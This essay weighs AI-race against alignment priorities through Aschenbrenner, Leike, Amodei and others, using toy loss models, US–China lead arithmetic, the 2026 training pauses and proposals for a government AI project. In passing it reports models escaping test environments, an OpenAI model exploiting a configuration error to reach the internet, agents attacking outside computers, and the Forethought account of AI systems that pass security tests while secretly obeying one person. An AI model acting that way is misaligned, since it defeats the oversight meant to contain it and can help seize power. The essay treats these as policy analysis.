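Philosophers who study the worst possible outcomes usually group permanent dictatorship with extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) surveys definitions of such outcomes, most of which cover any event about as bad as humanity dying out early. One of her examples is an oppressive regime that uses technology to take permanent control of the world and keeps most future people in very poor conditions.

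How extinction and dictatorship compare depends partly on population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Totalism values an outcome by adding up the welfare of everyone who ever lives. Under totalism, extinction loses the value of the whole future, while a dictatorship loses only the difference between the lives people lead under it and the lives they could have led. If an endless dictatorship still had 30% of the value of a free future, *d*, the loss from dictatorship as a fraction of the loss from extinction, would be 0.7. If most of its subjects had lives worse than no life at all, *d* would be above 1.

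Greaves notes that it is less clear how bad extinction is on a "person-affecting" view, which, roughly, judges outcomes by how they affect particular people. On theories that give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, extinction may not be bad at all, and a miserable dictatorship could easily be worse. People who hold such views will have a high *d* whatever they think of China.

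Losing control of AI also wouldn't necessarily mean extinction. Greaves points out that the replacement of humans by another kind of being need not be a catastrophe, provided the new beings had the intelligence and capacity for feeling that make human lives matter. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards the view that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. He argues that developers reward AI models for being kind and honest, whereas evolution often favoured selfishness in people. Someone willing to seize the world is also likely to be much worse than the average person, and might be sadistic or vengeful, which an AI with strange goals probably wouldn't be.

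Davidson calls his paper a rough note and gives several reasons against his own view. An AI that seized power would be misaligned, so its values might have gone wrong too. Future models will also spend much more of their training on automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness, and might fill the future with something worthless to people. This seems to be the most serious problem for his argument, especially since models have now broken out of test environments and into real companies. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* said several people there had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better.

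Karnofsky, on Cold Takes, also ranks misaligned AI as the worst outcome and a permanent dictatorship among the next worst, though he makes an exception for rulers who deliberately inflict suffering. A value of *d* below 1 but well above 0 seems reasonable for a permanent world dictatorship, and that range is wide enough to support either priority in the table. In the model, however, *d* applies to a Chinese victory, which might not lead to a permanent world dictatorship.

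### Would a Chinese victory mean permanent world dictatorship?

Every totalitarian regime so far has been temporary or is still young. War, resistance at home or the death of a leader ended those that fell, and AI might remove all of these threats. 80,000 Hours describes an AI that controls the state's military, surveillance and cybersecurity and keeps pursuing a dictator's aims long after his death. But new technology could also help his opponents share information and organise.

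Nobody could be certain that such a regime was permanent. Greaves gives the example of an AI-enabled worldwide takeover that seems very likely to last. People judging it shortly afterwards would still have to allow some chance that it would be short-lived. Suppose a permanent dictatorship has a loss of 0.8 and a temporary one has a loss close to 0, measured against the whole future. If there is a 50% chance that the regime lasts, *d* is 0.4, and alignment becomes the slightly better project in the first model.

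The regime might also not try to rule the world. *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture* suggests that Aschenbrenner compares the CCP too crudely to the Soviet Union. Its writer, who admits to not being an expert, has the impression that China cares mainly about its own security and territory, including Taiwan, and has little interest in dominating the world except to protect itself. This is weak evidence about a government that might soon have overwhelming power, but it is a reason not to treat world conquest as certain.

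This question matters more because Aschenbrenner's proposed deal promises China non-interference. Even after an American victory, the CCP could stay in power at home with the help of advanced AI. Lock-in inside China might therefore happen whoever wins, so most of *d* has to come from what a victorious China would do to everyone else.

Estimates of the risk depend on which outcomes people count. According to Althaus on the Effective Altruism Forum, the 80,000 Hours article puts the chance that a totalitarian regime will control the whole world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000. Althaus thinks the chance of one controlling a significant part of humanity's future is considerably higher. Neither is an estimate of what would follow if China built superintelligence first, but 1 in 30,000 is far below the model's 18% chance of lock-in. The model assumes that every aligned Chinese victory ends in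 dictatorship on the scale of *d*. If most would not, *d* has to be an average over all such victories and could be quite low.

### What if the American outcome is bad too?

The model optimistically counts an aligned American victory as no loss. *Risks of stable totalitarianism* includes the possibility that someone uses advanced AI to seize power in a previously non-totalitarian country, or takes over an international body that governments set up to manage dangerous technology. 80,000 Hours also interviewed Davidson about how AI could enable tiny groups to take power. His argument about human takeover applies to such groups as much as to the CCP.

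If *u* is the average loss after an aligned American victory, the formula becomes

$$L = m + (1-m)\,[\,qu + (1-q)d\,]$$

A lead now helps only to the extent that *d* is larger than *u*. With the original numbers and *u* = 0.1, the starting loss is 0.262. Raising *q* to 0.9 reduces it to 0.226, and halving *m* reduces it to 0.221. Even a small chance of American abuse therefore makes alignment the slightly better priority. If Americans were just as likely to abuse the power (*u* = *d*), a lead would be worthless in this model, but alignment would still help.

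An elected government with courts and a free press is less likely to establish a permanent dictatorship than a party that already rules without elections. But when Karnofsky asks which governments are least likely to use advanced technology to entrench one group's power, he writes that he doesn't feel great about any of them.

### Role and interest

Aschenbrenner and Leike were also writing for different people. Policymakers can fund power stations, restrict chip exports, demand better security and negotiate with China, all of which mostly affect *q* in the model. Leike was a senior manager at OpenAI writing to colleagues, who could give the alignment team more compute or delay a release, which mostly affects *m*. The two men could have written what they did even if they had the same beliefs about *q*, *m* and *d*.

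Situational Awareness supports this explanation. Aschenbrenner wrote that no AI company had shown much willingness to make costly tradeoffs for safety, and that the companies' safety committees were "pretty meaningless". Leike could have made the same criticism in his resignation thread. But their audiences can't explain all their differences, because Aschenbrenner also argued against a pause, while Leike said he would favour slowing down if alignment fell too far behind.

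A less charitable explanation is financial interest. Aschenbrenner urged the United States to build more chips and power, and in the same year he started a fund that invests in both. Karnofsky had given a warning that fits this case well. He said people would be drawn too easily to competition with other countries, partly because speeding up AI is "lucrative, exciting" and partly because beating a villain is more stirring than avoiding an accident. But Aschenbrenner may have invested because he already believed his forecasts, and some of his advice would be bad for such a fund. In Situational Awareness he praised export controls, which reduce American chipmakers' sales in China.

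Leike has interests as well. He led a team that would have gained compute and influence if OpenAI had taken his advice, and he had just lost an argument about resources. He now works for Anthropic, which competes partly on its reputation for safety and benefits if people believe that alignment is solvable and that careful companies should solve it. But he gave up one of the most senior alignment jobs in the field to make his complaint. Aschenbrenner's fund also has a large stake in Anthropic, so both men now stand to gain if the company does well, which makes it harder to explain their differences by money.

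None of this changes the values of *q*, *m* and *d*. An investor can be right that a lead would prevent a war, and an alignment researcher can be right that his team needs more chips. Motive matters more when readers have to take someone's word for what he saw. Leike had just quit when he described his team's shortage of compute, so it helps that Fortune separately reported OpenAI's broken promise. OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner before he gave his account of poor security, so it helps that Gladstone AI heard similar things from other insiders. His claim that a lead would be used to make AI safer isn't testimony, so readers can judge it without knowing about his fund.

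## Does a US lead buy time for alignment?

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that the United States could use part of a two-year lead for safety. It might pause for six months during the intelligence explosion, or move much of its computing power to alignment research. With only a two-month lead, he thinks it would have no margin, and fear of the CCP would drive it to build systems vastly smarter than people within months, without pausing.

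Aschenbrenner claims that a lead gives the US time to be cautious, not that it makes AI safe. Whether he is right depends on how large the lead is, whether anyone would use the time for safety, and whether the effort to extend the lead would leave any of it.

### How far behind is China?

Across dozens of tests, China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours. The research group Epoch AI finds an average gap of about seven months, a figure cited in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, a December 2026 article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk. The think tank Brookings puts the gap at several months or more.

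Epoch dates each model by its public release. This probably understates the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. ChinaTalk's writer adds two months to allow for this, a personal estimate that would make the lead about nine months. On any of these figures, the lead is much closer to Aschenbrenner's two months than to his two years.

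The US lead would be longer if Chinese companies had to work alone. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what those companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, looked at how capabilities have grown with compute and estimated that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It thinks Chinese companies recover about half of that through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic says that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months.

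80,000 Hours compares the benefit of distillation to having four times as many chips. The figures fit together if every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time. Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, so each is worth 13 / 4, or 3.25 months, and a fourfold increase is worth 6.5 months. If *R* is the ratio of American to Chinese compute, then without any copying

$$\text{lead in months} \approx 3.25 \times \log_2 R$$

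This is a rule of thumb, and there is little evidence for the distillation figure. The Institute for Progress relied partly on experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model.

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying close behind another. Chinese companies can buy the datasets and training tasks that American companies used a few months earlier, for far less money. They also read about techniques that already work, and some may steal secrets. ChinaTalk therefore thinks China gains somewhat more than 6.5 months from American work. American companies can run more experiments and also learn from China's published tricks, which weakens the objection that Chinese engineers use their chips more efficiently.

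Washington could widen the US lead by restricting China's access to American chips. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, but by the end of 2027 about two thirds of China's computing power will come from American chips. Chinese companies buy some of these chips, smuggle others, and rent most of the rest in foreign data centres. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. Enforcement can work. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

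Distillation is harder to stop. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures reduce the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99%, but it expects copiers to find ways around them. A developer who uses Claude to write software can still see the code and most of the actions Claude takes, and a Chinese company can train on those.

Even complete success wouldn't produce Aschenbrenner's two-year lead. Without drafting, the lead would be about 13 or 14 months. If China could use only its own chips, and the ratio of compute rose to match the ratio of chip production, the lead would be about 18 months by the rule of thumb. For a two-year lead, the US would need roughly 170 times China's compute.

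### What six months would cost

Suppose the United States has a lead of *L* months and stops improving its models for *P* months. China carries on at a fraction *r* of its usual pace. The lead afterwards is

$$L - rP$$

| Lead before a six-month pause | Lead afterwards if China keeps its usual pace | Lead afterwards if China slows to half its pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | China 4 months ahead | China 1 month ahead |
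| 6.5 months | 0.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 9 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 24 months | 18 months | 21 months |

Aschenbrenner is right that the US could easily delay six months for alignment if it had a two-year lead, but not if it had a two-month lead. Today's lead would be just about long enough for one such delay, with no time left for a second.

As long as China keeps its pace, the United States can't gain more time for alignment than the length of its lead, even by slowing down gradually. If American companies had a 6.5-month lead and worked at half speed for 13 months, they would make 6.5 months' worth of progress while China made 13. The lead would be gone, and alignment researchers would have gained 6.5 months.

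China might not keep its pace, though. ChinaTalk considers a case where American companies keep building models but hold each one back for an extra six months of testing. Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the real gap might not shrink and could even grow. If American companies halted development instead, Chinese companies could keep learning from the models already on the market, and would probably slow down only as they got close to the best of them. After that, they would have to advance without better American models to learn from.

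Aschenbrenner's other option, moving compute to alignment research, seems to use up less of the lead. If American companies gave alignment half their compute, *R* would fall from 16 to 8, and the lead would shrink once, by about 3.25 months, however long the arrangement lasted. Over a year, alignment researchers would get as much compute as in a six-month halt in which they had all of it. Giving them a fifth of the compute, the share OpenAI once promised Leike's team, would shorten the lead by about one month.

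These calculations stretch the rule of thumb, and they assume that researchers can use the extra compute well. If people need time to check what automated researchers find, as Bowkis and colleagues fear, more chips won't make up for the lost months. Still, the calculations suggest that the United States could give Leike much of what he asked for and keep the lead over China that Aschenbrenner wants.

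### Benchmarks and the race to superintelligence

Tests compare models that exist now. Aschenbrenner cares about who gets through the intelligence explosion first, and that also depends on how long each country takes. Suppose the United States starts its explosion *L* months before China and needs *T*<sub>US</sub> months to reach superintelligence, while China needs *T*<sub>C</sub>. The United States can pause for *P* months and still arrive first if

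$$P < L + T_C - T_{US}$$

If the United States has a 6.5-month head start and both countries need ten months, it can pause for up to 6.5 months without falling behind. If China needs 16 months because it has fewer chips to run automated researchers on, the limit rises to 12.5 months. If China needs only six because it skips precautions, the limit falls to 2.5. Aschenbrenner himself thinks a less cautious China that had stolen an automated researcher could outrun the United States. In that case, the head start would also be close to zero.

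There is some evidence on each side. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports a finding by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If Chinese companies get less of this help, they will fall further behind before anyone reaches superintelligence. On the other hand, in ChinaTalk's view, China has benefited most from following US companies, and come closest to matching them, in agentic coding, where a model writes and runs software by itself. AI research is mostly software work, so the gap may be smallest in the main skill required for an intelligence explosion.

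Aschenbrenner wants the US to keep enough of a lead to deter an attack, enforce safety rules and offer China a deal from a position of strength, so arriving first by two weeks would not be enough. Each month spent on alignment leaves one month less for those aims, so the US could not spend all of even a two-year lead on alignment.

### The pauses of 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

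OpenAI used much of the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it had fixed, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) lists Node.js among the affected programs. This work made OpenAI better at containing its models, but it wasn't research into making them less inclined to escape.

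Anthropic went further in November. It delayed pre-training, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if its safety and security weren't good enough by then. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build the next ones, though Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. Global News takes the difference as a sign of the commercial pressure on AI companies, but Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the wait later.

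OpenAI stopped for 11 days and Anthropic for six weeks. If all American companies had stopped for as long, the first stop would have used about 6% of a 6.5-month lead and the second about 21%. The two companies showed that they will give up some time for safety, but not that they would give up six months.

Other American companies carried on, so these pauses barely affected the national lead. But OpenAI and Anthropic risked losing ground to each other and to companies such as Google. On 30 November, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI's leaders complained that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that they were making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals kept to comparable standards. Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 likewise makes a pause depend on whether the company has a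 significant lead.

Aschenbrenner writes as if one actor, "we", held the US lead and could decide to use it for alignment work. But a cautious company that wants to do this can use only its own lead, and it can't stop the others. The government could stop all of them, but according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected the idea in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

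### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most prominent attempt to change this. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He had become convinced because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers that summer.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can now learn from models how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk.

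This is a good argument for saving a lead until it is most useful. A month of delay helps more when researchers have dangerous behaviour to study, and more still if they have automated researchers to help them. But waiting too long is also risky, because in a fast intelligence explosion the company may notice the right moment only after it has passed.

Amodei's year or two is also longer than the American lead. He acknowledges that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of the CCP, or its projects will overtake theirs, so he proposed three steps. First, companies would admit outside evaluators. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Finally, their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. The second step would address the problem OpenAI complained of, though competitors who agree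 to slow down together may need government help to stay within the law.

Amodei wants to keep the lead as large as possible. Transformer recounts that he was already describing an "entente strategy" in 2024, in which allied democracies would build AI quickly and deny their rivals chips. In May 2026 Anthropic set out two scenarios for 2028, one in which democracies have a commanding lead and one in which the CCP is close behind. It argued for tighter chip controls and action against distillation to avoid a "neck-and-neck" race. This reasoning is close to Aschenbrenner's, although Amodei now says that the leaders should slow down.

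Anthropic tries to lead a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says this works better for the leading company, but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Instead he wants laws requiring risk assessments, testing, outside evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing of the most advanced models.

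In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi thinks Amodei underrates the American lead, especially since China would find it hard to push the frontier forward after catching up. Zvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. The answer would show how much of Amodei's opposition to a pause comes from concern about China. Amodei's other reasons, that AI will bring great benefits and that careful companies can build it safely, would apply even if China stopped.

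Altman agreed that AI progress should be slower than it could be, but insisted that pacing doesn't mean stopping. In posts reported by Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026), he wrote that no competitive pressure on American companies could justify recklessness. He thought companies should first do what they could on their own and would need the government most for international coordination.

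### How large a lead would be enough?

Amodei's advice to get further ahead and then slow down has a problem if nobody decides beforehand how large a lead is enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that several people in Washington told her the United States needed stricter export controls to feel comfortable about pacing. When she asked how far ahead it would have to be, none of them had a clear answer.

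Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, thinks this is mostly a psychological problem. Measures of general ability keep showing China months behind, yet people keep saying it is catching up. When the tests look reassuring, people point to some other Chinese advantage, such as electricity, data or talent.

She finds most of these weak. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses nearly two thirds of it, and electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese companies also pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones.

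Tarun Chhabra, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told the Senate that China was investing heavily in energy, talent and compute, and that it lagged meaningfully only in compute (Chhabra, 2025). If he is right, the US lead could shrink quickly once China learned to make better chips in large numbers. That would be as much a reason to use the lead while it lasts as to save it.

Qian's point is damaging for Aschenbrenner, who sets the standard for a healthy lead at two years. The United States has never had a lead that long in this race and, on the figures above, isn't likely to get one. A leader who accepted this standard could therefore keep postponing any delay by saying that the lead was still too short. Aschenbrenner might reply that even a nine-month lead is worth having, which is true, but then he needs to say what the United States should do with nine months.

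### Can the race itself use up the lead?

The model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman described earlier has a second version, in which the teams know each other's skill. It connects a lead to safety directly. Suppose two teams are racing and the leader's skill is greater by Δ. The leader chooses a safety level *s*. The follower could just overtake it by choosing *s* − Δ, and its AI would then work with that probability. If the follower holds back, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the follower values that success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as *s* − Δ is no greater than *s*(1 − *e*). The safest level the leader can choose without losing is therefore

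$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

or full safety if this comes to more than 1.

Aschenbrenner is right that a larger lead allows more caution. With a lead of Δ = 0.2 and enmity of *e* = 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of *s* = 0.4, which still leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead raises *s* to 0.8. But if the effort to double the lead also doubles the enmity, *s* stays at 0.4 and the leader gains no safety. Export controls, secrecy and talk of decisive military power could all increase enmity, though nobody has measured by how much.

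Knowing the size of the gap can also raise the risk of disaster. If two teams' skills are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average gap is a third. The average chance of disaster is then two thirds when the teams know the gap, but a half when neither team knows its own skill or its rival's. A team that knows it is in a close race has more reason to skimp on safety. This is a little awkward for OpenAI, which has decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. Publishing could help companies agree on shared limits, but it also lets rivals see how close they are.

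A newer model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, allows for uncertainty about whether the prize exists and lets the harm from losing control exceed the value of winning. It has four possible outcomes: both sides pause, both race, both prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, argues that Amodei's plan assumes the last outcome and tries to address it by limiting China's chips. In the model, the follower stops sprinting when it fears a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips.

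That finding is about what China would want. Chip controls are meant to limit what it can do, so they could still keep a determined China from catching up. But the columnist's complaint about emphasis is fair, since Amodei's September essay had three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about accidents with Beijing. The CCP journal article in November warning that AI threatens human survival may matter here if it means Chinese leaders are becoming more afraid of losing control.

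The American lead can also shrink even if China's intentions don't change, because American progress gives Chinese companies better models to copy. A company that releases a stronger model to stay ahead of its American rivals may therefore add much less to the national lead than it appears to. This favours Aschenbrenner's security measures over racing faster, though he recommends both.

### Is China racing?

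If China isn't trying to reach superintelligence first, the United States has more time than the benchmark gap suggests. China's government has given more attention to putting AI to use than to reaching superintelligence. Brookings says China's national programmes aim to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, research, education and public services, although its military and security agencies have also long wanted AI. China's leading AI companies are also much poorer than their American competitors, and 80,000 Hours says the six largest together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

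When Washington let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off buying them, to protect the country's own chip industry. That decision is especially hard to reconcile with an all-out race, because a government that thought superintelligence was a year or two away would probably have taken every chip it could get. It makes more sense if Beijing is planning for a longer contest and wants to stop depending on American suppliers.

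Beijing hasn't tried to slow AI down either. Hanania finds this puzzling in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, because the Chinese state is so ready to suppress possible harms that the Chinese version of a video game trailer blurred out smoking and dancing. China's leaders may not believe in superintelligence, or they may think they can control it. Whatever the government believes, Chinese companies keep improving their models, and they might take the lead without having planned to if the American industry paused.

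American policy isn't consistent with an all-out race either. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defended speed by saying the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". But he also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales. By the rule of thumb, allowing China to double its compute would shorten the US lead by about 3.25 months, far more time than OpenAI gave up in September.

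### Slowing down together

People who favour speed reply to Amodei that an agreement with China would bind only the United States. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want America to Outsource Its Sovereignty* attacks the July letter in which AI company employees called for an international effort to pace development. It argues that satellites could not observe AI progress, and that inspectors could never check every company in a country as large and closed as China. It cites the Paris climate agreement as a warning, saying that the United States promised sharp, immediate cuts in emissions while China promised only to stop its own from growing by about 2030.

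The climate example mostly shows that a country can sign a bad bargain, and is weaker evidence of whether China would break a fair one. The point about verification is much stronger. Amodei's plan for China has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on self-improving AI, and he cites the SALT nuclear agreements as his example. SALT capped missiles, which satellites could count, but as the New Indian Express columnist points out, a data centre where AI is training its successor looks from the outside exactly like one where it is answering questions about recipes.

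The columnist's own example, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, is more useful. It prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground, because other countries could not detect underground tests from a distance. An early AI agreement could likewise be limited to what other countries can detect, such as the construction of very large data centres. China could still make progress inside the data centres it already had.

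Negotiators would also struggle to define what a speed limit measures. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* in September that nobody can measure the frontier. In recommendations written with colleagues, Fist and Khan avoid part of this problem by asking governments to define thresholds at which automated AI research becomes dangerous. A company that crossed one would have reason to shift resources from its riskiest research to safety work or wider use of existing AI. They also want the United States to develop verification technology and prepare for diplomacy while it extends its lead. They are not yet certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks.

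The two governments have begun talks, with little result so far. Around Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his second essay. China's official press was hostile to his first one. The *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. His support for chip controls makes that charge easy to believe in Beijing. The hotline doesn't limit how fast either country builds AI. Trump announced "joint guardrails" in November, but he gave too few details to tell whether they would limit the pace.

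Even a partial agreement could help a lot. If Chinese companies slowed to half their usual pace, a lead of 6.5 months would cover an American pause of 13 months, which is within the range Amodei wants. Americans would need some way to verify the slowdown.

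## Can governments be trusted with superintelligence?

Aschenbrenner's argument for an American lead depends on who would control the superintelligence. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he expects the US government to take charge of the most advanced AI by 2027 or 2028. He presents this mainly as a forecast, and finds it absurd to think that officials who understood superintelligence would leave it to a San Francisco startup. He also thinks government control would be the least bad choice, whichever party held the White House.

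This position is unusual for Aschenbrenner, who writes that he would "almost never advocate for heavy government involvement in technology or industry", and that he felt the same about AGI until he worked at an AI company. Dubach describes his proposal as a demand for the largest peacetime nationalisation of industry in American history, and contrasts it with this general reluctance. Aschenbrenner has something looser than nationalisation in mind, though.

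### What The Project would be

Aschenbrenner compares The Project to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, private companies that build weapons under contract. The AI companies, the big cloud providers and the government might set up a joint venture, which the companies would join "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. A few hundred of the best researchers would move to a secure site, and allied democracies would contribute people and resources. Once the most dangerous period had passed, companies could develop civilian uses on their own, as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

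Aschenbrenner expects officials to respond to AI late and clumsily, but to act once the danger is close enough, as they did with Covid and the atomic bomb. In early March 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved trillions in spending. After Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort didn't begin until December 1941. Gibbons (2026), however, argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

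### Why he prefers the government to the companies

Aschenbrenner's first reason is security. He thinks no private company could stop Chinese intelligence from stealing model weights if China made the theft a top priority. Protecting the weights would require vetting and constantly monitoring researchers, getting help from US intelligence agencies, and posting guards at the data centres.

Aschenbrenner also wants what he calls a sane chain of command. He argues that if superintelligence is a weapon, the head of a company shouldn't control it, any more than Elon Musk should control the nuclear arsenal. He thinks a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and that employees couldn't prevent this by refusing to help, because AI would already be doing most of their work.

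Aschenbrenner's third reason for favoring a government project is safety. Competing companies might never agree to use an American lead for alignment research, whereas a single project could decide to. He also doubts that regulation could keep up with an intelligence explosion, when the situation would change every week. He isn't confident that the government would choose well, but he thinks leaving the choice to startups comes close to "praying for the best".

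Aschenbrenner gives what he calls a Burkean answer to the worry that the government might abuse such power, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who trusted long-tested institutions over new designs. He argues that the constitution, the courts, the laws and the habits of officials have restrained American governments for more than two centuries, while the structures AI companies invented to govern themselves collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He adds that the US military could already seize power, and Americans don't guard against this by giving companies their own nuclear weapons.

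### When soldiers are no longer needed

Aschenbrenner relies on habits such as generals refusing illegal orders. This protection works because a president needs generals, and generals need soldiers.

In *AI-enabled coups*, a report from the research institute Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain how AI could remove a leader's need for human supporters, much as Aschenbrenner does for dictators. They note in their summary that a government needs civil servants as well as soldiers, but a leader would need neither if he could replace them all with AI systems loyal only to him.

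The head of an AI project could also prepare a coup by training systems that appear to serve the state but secretly obey him. *AI-Enabled Coups* gives the example of military robots that pass their security tests and later help to seize power. A few senior people might instead keep the best AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons until nobody could resist them. Davidson and his colleagues think that the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

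Aschenbrenner's argument about chief executives also applies to presidents. If a chief executive wouldn't need his employees because AI did their work, a president wouldn't need his soldiers for the same reason. Aschenbrenner sees the temptation but trusts American institutions to resist it. But if those institutions succeeded for two centuries partly because ordinary people had to carry out every order, their record is weaker evidence about the future.

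This objection comes from Forethought, not from Leike's resignation thread. Leike has said he wants to stop AI from giving more power to people who already have a lot, but he hasn't used this related worry as an argument against government control.

Keeping superintelligence in private hands doesn't avoid the danger either, since the leader of an AI company could attempt the same thing with less oversight. The most important factor is probably how many independent people and institutions would have to agree before anyone could use the most powerful systems.

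### Safeguards, and what The Project would do to them

Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to make and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best AI with several independent parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

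Audits for secret loyalties would draw on the tests with deliberately misaligned models that Leike's team planned at OpenAI. A robot that secretly serves one man is misaligned from the army's point of view, so alignment research can help prevent this kind of coup. It does much less to stop a ruler who openly uses loyal machines, because he wants them to obey reliably.

The other proposals fit badly with The Project. If the leading companies merge, the government no longer has several independent suppliers. If security requires keeping the models at one guarded site, few outsiders can examine or use them. In place of these proposals, Aschenbrenner wants Congress involved, and he suggests in a footnote that the Senate confirm the key officials, partly because Congress and even the vice president knew nothing about the Manhattan Project. He also thinks allied governments could act as a check.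 But he says hardly anyone has worked out how the checks would operate, which he considers one of the most important questions about AI.

The earlier model, with its invented numbers, can show how much depends on the answer. It gave an expected loss of 0.262 when the average loss after an American victory, *u*, was 0.1, which is what a one-in-five chance of an outcome as bad as a Chinese victory would produce. Suppose The Project raises the chance of winning from 80% to 90%. The loss becomes

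$$L = 0.145 + 0.81u$$

so the whole benefit disappears if *u* rises above about 0.144, or a 29% chance of the bad outcome. If The Project also halves the risk of misalignment, *u* can rise to about 0.19, or a 38% chance, before the country is worse off. So even a project that wins the race and improves safety could be a bad bargain if it makes abuse twice as likely.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

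Anthropic and the Pentagon have already disputed who decides what the US military may do with AI. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the Pentagon asked in January 2026 to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow their use for domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. A Pentagon spokesman replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that work without human involvement.

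Judging by their public statements, the two sides disagreed less about what the military should do than about who could forbid it. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Aschenbrenner makes a very similar argument about the chain of command.

On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. The government could have just ended the contract. Thubron reports in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that no American company seems to have received the supply chain risk label before. The government has more often applied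 it to companies tied to foreign adversaries.

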